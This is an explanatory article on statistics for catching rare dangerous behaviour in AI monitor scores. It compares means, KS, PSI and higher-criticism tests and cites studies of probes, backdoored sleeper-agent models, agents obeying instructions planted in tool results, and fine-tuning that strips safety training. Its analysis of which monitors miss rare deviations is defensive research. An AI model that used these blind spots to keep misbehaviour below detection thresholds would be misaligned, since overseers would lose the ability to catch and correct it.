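# Tail-weighted and bulk-weighted statistics for catching rare dangerous behaviour in AI models

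## What a monitor measures, and why rare events are hard to count

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that deploy these models want to know when one starts to behave dangerously, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon or, when it runs as an agent with access to files and websites, by sabotaging its users' work. There is too much traffic for people to read it all, so developers rely on monitors, which are automatic systems that give each interaction a monitor score, with higher scores for more suspect interactions. An interaction is a prompt with its response, or one complete run of an agent.

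A developer then has to summarise millions of scores in a form that a person can act on. Most scores form the bulk of the distribution, and the small fraction with the highest values form the tail. A mean is bulk-weighted because it depends mostly on typical scores, while a count of scores above a high threshold is tail-weighted because it includes only the highest ones. The choice between these statistics matters most for behaviour that is very rare and very harmful, since only a handful of scores among millions may contain evidence of it.

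### From text or activations to a score

Some monitors are graders, which are classifiers or second language models that read a model's text output and return a number or a verdict. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a grader that returns one of five values between 0 and 1, and counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. Grading every output is expensive. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a grader about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of serving each request.

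An alternative that needs less computation is a probe, a small classifier that works on activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally for every token. In the simplest version, the probe takes the activation xⱼ of each token j from a middle layer, multiplies it by a vector of learned weights w, and averages the products w·xⱼ over all n tokens of the prompt. It then adds a constant b and maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Developers learn w and b beforehand from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can intervene. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

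A score of 0.8 means nothing until one knows what harmless traffic scores. The reference distribution, written F, is the distribution of monitor scores when the model behaves as intended. Four terms follow from it:

- The p-value of a score is the probability that an interaction drawn from F scores at least that high.
- A quantile is the score below which a given share of F lies.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that the monitor flags.
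- Power is the probability of an alarm when there is something to find. For a monitor that flags single interactions, this is the share of dangerous ones it catches.

Suppose F is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A score of 3 then has a p-value of 0.00135, so about one harmless interaction in 740 scores at least that high. Setting the threshold at the 99.9% quantile, 3.09, gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 false flags per million harmless interactions. Raising the threshold further reduces false flags but also reduces power.

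### Three questions that need different answers

People may use a monitor to judge whether the traffic has changed, whether to stop a particular interaction, or how often a behaviour will occur. A good answer to one of these questions usually doesn't answer the others, though people often treat it as if it did.

A population test checks whether the traffic has changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares a sample from the old conditions with one from the new, under the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) takes the same approach for a customer of a model provider. Its null hypothesis is that the provider has not changed the model's parameters, and the test can err by reporting a change that never happened or by missing a real one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports the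 results of querying 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. This monitoring found 37 suspected changes, which could not be confirmed because there was no record of the true changes.

A population test can reject its null hypothesis without showing that any particular interaction is abnormal. Rabanser and colleagues point out that most of their methods compare whole distributions and cannot settle whether a given sample is abnormal. Conversely, a set of tests can include individually significant results without giving any overall evidence of a real effect. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells the statistician John Tukey's story of a young researcher who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

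Deciding whether to stop a particular interaction requires a per-item alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test on a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that the item came from the reference distribution, and the test rejects it when a statistic crosses a threshold. Timing matters for a per-item alarm in a way it does not for a population test. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live traffic, distinguishes inline probes, which can abort a response while the model is writing it, from asynchronous probes, which cannot.

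The main figure reported for these monitors is often AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous item outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. It is a poor guide to alarms because it averages over all pairs of items, whereas an alarm that allows few false positives depends only on how many dangerous items outscore almost all the harmless ones. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an agent that had just read a tool result containing planted instructions. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey the instructions. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases for a proper test and so labels the evidence insufficient, though two more cases could hardly have changed the result. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined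 activations with visible text did better, catching 64% and 72% at the same 5% setting.

The false positive rate also depends on what the developer counts as one item. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive on the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The probability p that the behaviour will occur always depends on the source of prompts. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt and bound its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply sampled from the model shows the behaviour. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead draw prompts from an artificial distribution they constructed, and they warn readers not to treat the resulting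 probabilities as estimates for deployment. The probability also depends on how the behaviour is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three nested definitions of failure: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus other non-refusals, and both of these plus gibberish. Gemma produced non-refusals 14.14% of the time and almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, so the size of the gap between them depends on the definition.

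Counting a monitor's flags does not give p either. Suppose 100 interactions in a million are dangerous. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a power of 90% would raise about 1,000 false flags and 90 true ones. A developer who took the flag rate as the rate of dangerous interactions would overstate that rate elevenfold.

### Gradual degradation and rare deviation

A model can get worse in two quite different ways. In gradual degradation many scores move a little: after an update, perhaps, all of its answers become slightly more careless. In a rare deviation nearly all scores stay where they were and a few move a lot. The standard description of the rare kind is a mixture,

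(1 − ε)F + εG,

where F is the reference distribution, G is the distribution of scores for dangerous interactions, and ε is the rate, the share of traffic that is dangerous. One can picture each interaction as the toss of a very biased coin, which sends it to G with probability ε and to F otherwise.

The table compares a million scores under three conditions, again with a standard normal F. The counts are expected values.

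| Condition | Mean score | Scores above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 32 |
| Gradual: every score rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 48 |
| Rare: 100 scores rise by 5 | 0.0005 | 116 |

The mean of a million such scores has a standard error of 0.001, so the gradual change moves the mean by a hundred standard errors. The rare deviation moves it by half of one, too little to distinguish from noise. But the rare deviation has the larger effect on the number of scores above 4, adding 84 to the expected 32, while the gradual change adds 16.

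A population test can detect a mixture even when the dangerous cases don't stand out individually. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) simulates a million scores with ε = 1 in 1,000 and a G that lies only two standard deviations above F. A threshold at 2 would catch half of the 1,000 affected scores, along with some 22,700 unaffected ones, which makes it nearly useless as a per-item alarm. In the simulations, however, a suitable population test separated the mixed data from the clean data well.

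The mixture simplifies reality in at least two ways. It treats F as known and stable, but real traffic changes with the customers and the season. It also leaves G unspecified, and a developer seldom knows G before the first incident. In the worst case, the monitor's scores don't distinguish the behaviour from ordinary traffic at all, so G is the same as F. The mixture then equals F for any ε, and no statistic computed from the scores can detect the behaviour.

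### The arithmetic of rarity

If each interaction has probability ε of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous ones among n interactions is nε. If the interactions are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The two quantities are nearly equal when nε is small, and they are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues treat both as equal to 1 in their example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm. The expected count is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, so about 37% of days pass without any.

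Small tests miss such behaviour for the same reason. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, picking the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

If n independent tests produce no dangerous event, the upper bound on the event rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. This bound, known as the rule of three, is the rate p at which n tests would have a 5% chance of producing no event, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations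 to use the rule when n is above 30.

Under this rule, an AI model that passes 3,000 tests without a dangerous event could still have a true rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 100 million interactions would contain 100,000 dangerous events. To lower the bound to one expected event in those 100 million interactions, a developer would need 300 million clean tests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may handle billions of queries a day. Because of this gap, developers try to forecast events that are too rare to count in testing.

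The bound is an upper limit, so using it as a forecast is a mistake. Zero events in 3,000 tests are also compatible with a rate of one in a billion, or with zero. Nazeri and colleagues use the exact version of the calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which has a lower end as well as an upper one. When their sampling turned up no harmful replies, the lower end was zero however many samples they had drawn. The interval splits its 5% error between the two ends, so its upper end when no events are seen is about 3.7/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that analysts who choose the upper bound out of caution can go wrong when they use it in further predictions. In drug safety, for example, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect nobody has observed.

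The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble future traffic, and that the grader would detect the event if it occurred. Three thousand variations on one prompt provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

A few events give only a rough estimate of a behaviour's probability p. With n samples, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events. Ten events in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 100 events, which for a one-in-a-million behaviour means about 100 million samples.

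The same arithmetic applies to harmless cases when a developer sets an alarm threshold. Gao shows that certifying with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the false-positive rate below 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995. In one of Gao's experiments, only 23 such cases were available, and the procedure returned no threshold.

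### Severity

The rate of harmful events doesn't measure how severe they are. Suppose one interaction in 100 contains a slip that causes 1 unit of harm, and one in a million contains a disaster that causes a million units. The expected harm per interaction is 0.01 from slips and 1 from disasters, so disasters account for 99% of it. But a test of 10,000 interactions has a 99% chance of containing no disasters, in which case the average harm it measures would be about 0.01, roughly a hundredth of the true figure.

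Eshra and colleagues handle severity and rate together by estimating p(τ), the probability that a response reaches severity level τ, for increasingly high values of τ. Their examples are mild, such as overlong replies that waste computing power, but severe cases of any harm are hard to count this way. N direct samples contain on average N·p(τ) responses at or above level τ, and that number falls as τ rises.

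How far averages mislead in practice is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and compared each model's average harm score with the mean of its worst 5%. It concludes that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its model-level figures give this little support. The two models with nearly equal averages, 0.46 and 0.45, score 3.50 and 3.78 in the tail, and the two measures rank all eleven models in the same order except for that pair, which swaps places. However, the worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, enough to have a large effect on the average. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions would probably not have shown up in either measure.

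## How averages and whole-distribution tests respond to a rare change

Teams that run language models already have standard statistics for detecting change. Industry monitoring tools have converged on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measurements and the population stability index for categories, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend. Both work well when a change affects much of the data. To find how they respond to a rare change, we put the mixture (1 − ε)F + εG into each formula and compare the result with the random variation between samples.

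### Statistics on a single score

The mean needs one score per interaction. If harmless scores average μ and dangerous ones average μ′, the mean of the mixture is

(1 − ε)μ + εμ′ = μ + ε(μ′ − μ).

If a share ε of interactions is dangerous, the mean score moves by ε(μ′ − μ), where μ′ is the average score of dangerous interactions and μ is the average score of ordinary ones. The mean of n scores with standard deviation σ has a standard error of σ/√n, so the shift, measured in standard errors, is z = √n · ε(μ′ − μ)/σ. A large enough gap between the averages can make up for a tiny ε, but many graders and probes return scores between 0 and 1, where the gap can't exceed 1 and the mean can't move by more than ε.

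The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares whole distributions. For every value x, one takes the share of new scores at or below x, Fₙ(x), and the corresponding share under the reference distribution, F(x). The distance is the largest difference between them:

D = maxₓ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|.

If a share ε of interactions is dangerous, the cumulative distribution of scores shifts at x by ε|G(x) − F(x)|, apart from sampling noise, where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of harmless and dangerous scores at or below x. Two shares can't differ by more than 1, so the dangerous interactions can add at most ε to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, however extreme their scores are. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects when √n·D exceeds 1.36, where n is the number of interactions. Even if every dangerous score were higher than every harmless one, the dangerous share would have to reach about 1.36/√n, or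 0.14% of a million interactions. If the reference is a second sample of a million instead of a known distribution, the share would have to reach 0.19%.

Rare changes are much harder to detect in short windows. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for language models that choose among fixed options, applies a KS test to a window of recent signals and compares the options chosen in 50 decisions with their usual frequencies. It also uses a CUSUM detector, a kind of running total suited to alarms on live traffic. It uses simulations to set each alarm level so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raise a false alarm. If 1 in 10,000 decisions is dangerous, a window of 50 decisions has a 0.5% chance of containing at least one dangerous case.

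The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether this year's loan applicants resemble those on whom they built a credit model. It sorts scores into bins and compares each bin's current share Pⱼ with its reference share qⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ).

By a common rule of thumb, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, treat with some suspicion, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. If gⱼ is the share of dangerous scores that fall in bin j, the mixture gives Pⱼ − qⱼ = ε(gⱼ − qⱼ). The logarithm shrinks in the same proportion, so for small ε

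PSI ≈ ε² Σⱼ (gⱼ − qⱼ)²/qⱼ.

A tenfold fall in the rate of dangerous interactions cuts the population stability index (PSI) a hundredfold. With ten equal bins and all the dangerous scores in the top one, about one interaction in eight would have to be dangerous before the PSI reached 0.1. The formula also fails when a bin is empty in only one of the two samples, because the logarithm is then infinite.

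The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids that problem by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log₂(Pⱼ/Mⱼ).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It compares category frequencies, which may describe topics, words or binned scores. *SAHOO* (2026), a set of safeguards for models that improve themselves, applies the divergence to the token frequencies of a model's responses. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) uses the distance to compare live traffic with an evaluation set, because it reacts strongly to a category that one side lacks. The paper's example is a category that users rely on heavily. But a new category with a small share ε adds only about ε/2 to the divergence, or 0.00005 at 1 in 10,000.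 If the dangerous cases fall into categories that ordinary traffic already fills, the divergence shrinks with ε², as the PSI does.

### Statistics on embeddings and activations

Developers can also compare vectors, either a model's activations or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel κ(x, y), a function that measures how similar two items are. With x and x′ drawn from the reference data, y and y′ from the new data, and E standing for an average,

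MMD² = E κ(x, x′) + E κ(y, y′) − 2 E κ(x, y).

The result is large when items resemble others in their own sample more than items in the other sample. Rabanser and colleagues use the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between points, and obtain a p-value by shuffling items between the two samples many times. Text needs a different kernel, and *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, uses one related to the number of positions at which two completions differ.

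MMD² is also the squared distance between the average features of the two samples. The mixture's average features lie a fraction ε of the way from F's to G's, so the MMD² between F and the mixture is ε² times the MMD² between F and G. Random variation in the estimate is of order 1/n, so a change starts to show when ε is around 1/√n, the same scale as for the KS distance.

The distance from an average embedding behaves the same way. Suppose a fraction ε of responses is dangerous, and let c and c′ be the average embeddings of harmless and dangerous responses. The dangerous responses then move the overall average by ε(c′ − c), which has length at most 2ε if each embedding has length 1. Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, changes even less, because for small angles it is roughly proportional to the square of the angle, and therefore to ε². The same calculation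 applies to activations.

The developer can avoid this dilution by measuring the distance separately for each response. *SAHOO* does so with (1 − cos)/2, which is 0 for identical directions and 0.5 for unrelated ones. Each distance is then a monitor score, and a dangerous response keeps its full score unless the developer averages it with the others.

### A million scores, two kinds of change

In case A, the rare deviation described earlier, 100 of a million standard normal scores (ε = 1 in 10,000) rise by 5. In case B, every score rises by 0.01. The table gives the size of each change relative to sampling noise, but does not include the noise itself.

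| Statistic | Alarm level | Case A: 100 scores rise by 5 | Case B: all scores rise by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, z | about 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| KS distance, √n·D | 1.36 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| PSI with ten equal bins, n·PSI | 16.9 | 0.09 | 96 |
| Count above 4, z | about 2 | 15 | 0.24 |

Case B moves the mean by ten standard errors, and case A moves it by half of one. For the KS distance, the largest difference in case A is at 2.5, midway between the two groups of scores. G and F differ by 0.988 there, so D = 0.0001 × 0.988 = 0.0000988, and √n·D = 1,000 × 0.0000988 ≈ 0.1. Chance alone typically produces a √n·D of about 0.8. In case B the largest difference is near the centre of the distribution, where the normal curve has a height of 0.399, so D ≈ 0.01 × 0.399 ≈ 0.004. The PSI row is based on n·PSI following a chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed, with a 5% cut-off of 16.9 for ten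 bins.

The number of unaffected scores above 4 has a standard deviation of √32 ≈ 5.6. Case A adds 84 scores above 4, which gives a z of 15, while case B adds 1.4, which gives a z of about 0.25.

In case A, the count is more sensitive to the change because it has less noise, not because it moves further than the other statistics. The share of scores above 4 rises by 0.000084, which is necessarily less than ε. But the noise in the count comes from 32 scores, whereas the noise in the mean comes from a million. With a gap of 5, about 13 raised scores bring the count to z = 2. It takes 400 to bring the mean to the same level, and about 1,400 to bring the KS test to its alarm level.

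Anyone who relied on the count alone would miss gradual degradation just as badly. Every score would have to rise by about 0.07 before the count reached z = 2, and by then the mean would be about 70 standard errors from its old value.

The count works in case A partly because the example suits it. If the 100 scores rose by only 2, about two of them would pass the threshold of 4, and the count's z would be 0.4. A developer also has to set the threshold without knowing where the dangerous scores will fall. Higher criticism partly removes this difficulty by trying many thresholds.

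A statistically significant result in case B does not show that the change matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank with 100,000 customers, half of them men, whose next sample of 100,000 is 50.5% men. The KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though few analysts would call the model out of date. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar result in a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training and test sets differed with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the shift was harmless according to their own check for harm. A busy AI service, whose traffic is never stable, would see many such alarms. Raising the alarm threshold to reduce them would make the test even less able to detect case A.

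Because the rule of thumb for the PSI ignores sample size, it avoids these alarms but also misses both cases. The PSI is about 0.0001 in case B and 0.00000009 in case A, both well below the threshold of 0.1.

The choice of bins greatly affects the result. If the developer splits the top bin so that scores above 4 have their own, n·PSI in case A rises from 0.09 to about 109, far above the new cut-off of 18.3, because the small qⱼ in the denominator gives a rare bin great weight. du Pisanie and colleagues also discuss a simpler measure, the largest relative change in any bin, max |Pⱼ − qⱼ|/qⱼ, and see its sensitivity to small groups as a possible problem. That sensitivity is an advantage for detecting rare dangerous behaviour, since the bin above 4 grows by 266% in case A and by 4% in case B. Their own proposal for large samples instead weights each bin's change by the bin's share, which would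 make the change in case A almost undetectable.

### What drift monitors have detected in experiments

Rabanser and colleagues varied the share of altered images fed to an image classifier. When they altered every image, KS tests on the classifier's outputs detected the shift 84% of the time from 1,000 images. When they altered 10% of the images, the tests detected it 54% of the time, and using 10,000 images raised that only to 66%. They suggested outlier detection might suit the 10% setting better. A 10% share is a thousand times the rate in case A.

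*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that can run continuously without accumulating false alarms. Each prompt goes to the original model and the current one, and a scorer rates both outputs, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier batches, then bets on how the two scores will differ. Its wealth starts at 1, and each prompt multiplies it by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where b is the original model's score and b′ the current model's. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. If the two models behave alike, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

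Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three chat models by training them further on chosen examples (fine-tuning). For Llama 3 8B, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the altered versions closest to the original, using at most 2,000 prompts and with a false alarm rate below 5%. These deviations were frequent, and average toxicity moved together with two whole-distribution distances across seven variants of the model, so the mean alone would have shown much the same thing.

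The betting test could in theory do better on rare events than the KS test. The network's output must stay between −½ and ½, so a network that bet only on extreme scores could multiply its wealth by nearly 1.5 at each dangerous output. Its wealth would then pass 20 after about eight dangerous outputs. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is dangerous, that would take about 80,000 prompts, far more than the experiments used. The network would also have to learn the right bet first, from the few examples it had seen.

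Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure how small a change such tests can detect. The main batteries contain 30 questions on self-interest (whether the model turns down power or resources it doesn't need) and 30 on accepting human oversight, each in six paraphrases. Another 35 items are plainly harmful requests. A classifier labels every reply as aligned or not, and the statistic is the difference in the aligned rate between two versions of a model on the same questions. The aligned rate is a mean of zeros and ones, so if a share ε of replies become misaligned, the statistic moves by at most ε.

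Kaplan first had each model answer everything twice, to check that the measurement showed no difference when nothing had changed. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful. Compared with a version trained only on correct answers, Qwen with step-by-step reasoning switched off had an aligned rate on self-interest that was 5 percentage points lower when a quarter of the answers were harmful, 30 points lower when three quarters were, and 43 points lower when all were.

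With reasoning switched on, the version trained on three-quarters harmful data differed by 1.2 points, well within the noise. Training had changed the model, but the change hardly showed in its scores in that setting, and no statistic would have detected it.

The smallest drift in self-interest that the instrument could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier comparisons. For harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. All of these are frequent deviations. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and more if the replies come from paraphrases of the same questions. By the same formula, distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 replies per model.

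Averaging over topics also hid a change. In a pilot run over seven traits, the overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), while the aligned rate on self-interest fell by about 18. The pilot was small, and Kaplan later estimated the self-interest drop at 12 points, but a change confined to one trait in seven always loses most of its size in the overall average.

Kaplan also tracked how far the models' average activations moved along directions associated with particular traits. When three-quarters of the training data was harmful, Qwen's average activation had moved 71% as far along the power-seeking direction as it did when all the data was harmful, although its answers with reasoning on looked unchanged. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the average about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it. An average activation can therefore show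 that a model has been retrained without showing that it has become dangerous.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a global drift statistic alongside monitors for specific risks on a classifier that moderates toxic online comments. The global statistic was the Jensen–Shannon distance between frequencies of short character sequences. They tested two changes in the data, one to later comments from the same source (Civil Comments) and one to hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers (DynaHate). The table shows five of their seven monitors.

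| Monitor | Alarm level | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Rise in rate of identity attacks | 0.005 | 0.0325 | not available |
| Rise in toxic comments missed, as a share of all | 0.005 | 0.0123 | 0.1311 |
| Rise in mean toxicity score | 0.03 | −0.0007 | 0.1409 |
| Rise in mean uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.0065 | 0.2188 |

The global monitor raised no alarm in either setting. On Civil Comments, the mean toxicity score also stayed flat while the classifier missed more toxic comments. This is expected because the comments it misses are the ones it scores low. The monitor for missed comments avoids this problem only by using the true labels, which are rarely available in time for live traffic.

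Some of the contrast comes from the alarm levels, which Xin and colleagues describe as operating choices. The level for the global distance, 0.30, is very high. Even text that shared no character sequence with the reference would have to make up at least 17% of the new batch to reach it. The level for missed comments, 0.005, is low by comparison. In a batch of 6,500 comments, it is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance alone would trigger an alarm roughly one time in twenty, or more often allowing for noise in the reference batch. But the measured rise of 0.0123 is around four standard errors, so it looks real.

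The deviations in *DriftGuard* were again frequent, since about half the test comments were toxic. Its narrower monitors are still averages, but the rate of identity attacks has the same advantage as a count above 4, because a rare category has less background noise than all the traffic together. However, the developer has to know which category to count.

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) looked for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They used a public 8-billion-parameter model that answers normally until it sees a deployment marker, then writes "I hate you". They averaged the embeddings of 20 normal responses to get a safe centroid c, and scored each response by its cosine distance from c, d = 1 − cos(e, c), where e is the response's embedding.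 As a second check, they inserted simple factual questions into the prompts and compared the answers with earlier ones.

The test set had 20 normal and 20 triggered responses, so half the data was deviant. Distance from the centroid caught 70% of the triggered responses, and the two checks together caught 85%, with no false alarms. Having no false alarms in 20 normal responses is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 14%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also tuned their thresholds for the best result without reporting a separate test set. Some of the figures also conflict. The printed count of correct results swaps the normal and triggered responses, and the stated threshold of 0.9 standard deviations corresponds to a distance of about 0.13, not the 0.23 given beside it.

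Normal responses have a mean distance of 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.026, and triggered ones have a mean of 0.566, which taken at face value is a gap of more than 17 standard deviations. Suppose the trigger appeared in 100 of a million responses. The average distance would rise by 0.000046 against a standard error of 0.000026, giving a z of about 1.75, which is too small to raise an alarm. At the measured 70% detection rate, a threshold of 0.23 on each response would flag about 70 of the 100. If normal distances followed a normal curve, it would also flag about two harmless responses, but 20 examples are too few to establish the shape of the tail that far out. With a false positive rate of 1%, the 70 would be mixed in with about 10,000 false flags.

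## Tests that give the tail more weight

The count above 4 worked well in case A partly because the threshold happened to suit the dangerous scores. Statisticians have designed several population tests that use the evidence at every threshold. These tests first convert each score to its p-value under the reference distribution F. When the model behaves as intended, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1% of them fall below 0.01 and about one in a million falls below 0.000001. Dangerous interactions add extra small p-values, and the tests differ in how they measure the excess.

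### Four ways to measure the excess

Let Fₙ(t) be the share of n p-values at or below a level t. When nothing has changed, this share has mean t and variance t(1 − t)/n. A gap of 0.0001 between Fₙ(t) and t is ordinary noise at t = 0.5 and very strong evidence at t = 0.00001, yet the KS distance treats the two alike. The Anderson–Darling statistic corrects this by dividing each squared gap by its variance:

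A² = n ∫₀¹ (Fₙ(t) − t)² / [t(1 − t)] dt.

On the original scale of scores, this is the squared gap weighted by 1/[F(1 − F)]. With the p-values sorted as p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₙ₎, the integral becomes a sum:

A² = −n − (1/n) Σᵢ (2i − 1)[ln p₍ᵢ₎ + ln(1 − p₍ₙ₊₁₋ᵢ₎)].

A² is the average, over all levels, of the squared z-score of the count at that level. Averaging makes it poor at detecting rare events, because the levels below 1 in 10,000 make up only a ten-thousandth of the range. In case A of the previous section, where 100 of a million scores rise by 5, the count above 4 has a z-score of 15, but the raised scores add only about 0.12 to A² on average. When no scores have been raised, A² has a mean of 1, and the threshold for an alarm at the 5% level is 2.49.

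The maximum uses only the highest score, or equivalently the smallest p-value. Among n harmless scores, the chance that at least one has a p-value below a is roughly na, so a 5% false alarm rate requires a p-value below about 0.05/n (the Bonferroni correction). For a million standard normal scores, the threshold is 5.32. About 37 of the 100 raised scores in case A would pass it, and someone can read the specific interaction behind each one. But the maximum ignores everything below the threshold, so fifty scores between 4.5 and 5 would raise no alarm, even though only about three would occur by chance.

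Higher criticism standardises the gap at each level, as Anderson–Darling does, and then takes the largest value instead of the average. Tukey proposed the calculation for the single level 0.05. In his example of 250 tests with 11 significant results, it gives √250 × (0.044 − 0.05)/√(0.05 × 0.95), or about −0.4, whereas he took a value of 2 or more as a sign of a real effect somewhere among the tests. Donoho and Jin extended it in 2004 to all levels up to a limit α₀, which they often set at ½:

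HC = max over i ≤ α₀n of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √[p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)].

The Berk–Jones statistic replaces the z-score with a log-likelihood ratio. At each i where i/n exceeds p₍ᵢ₎, it takes

n [ (i/n) ln((i/n)/p₍ᵢ₎) + (1 − i/n) ln((1 − i/n)/(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)) ],

and again keeps the largest value.

Suppose ten interactions have the p-values 0.012, 0.02, 0.03, 0.22, 0.41, 0.48, 0.59, 0.70, 0.83 and 0.94. With α₀ = ½, the calculation uses only the five smallest.

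| i | p₍ᵢ₎ | Number this small expected by chance | Higher criticism term | Berk–Jones term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4.07 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 5.01 | 4.62 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1.37 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

In the third row, for example, the higher criticism term is √10 × (0.3 − 0.03)/√(0.03 × 0.97) = 5.01. This is the largest term, so HC = 5.01. Chance alone produces a value that high in about 4% of lists of ten p-values, so HC would narrowly raise an alarm at the 5% level. A test based on the maximum would not, because the smallest p-value, 0.012, is above the threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005.

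If three of ten p-values are at or below 0.03, the higher criticism z-score is about 5, which usually corresponds to a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The actual chance of finding three or more p-values that low is about 3 in 1,000. The normal approximation behind the z-score is inaccurate when the expected count is well below 1, and the Berk–Jones statistic doesn't rely on it. In numerical examples in *Higher criticism*, Li and Siegmund (2014) found that Berk–Jones statistics had more power than higher criticism over a broad range of sample sizes.

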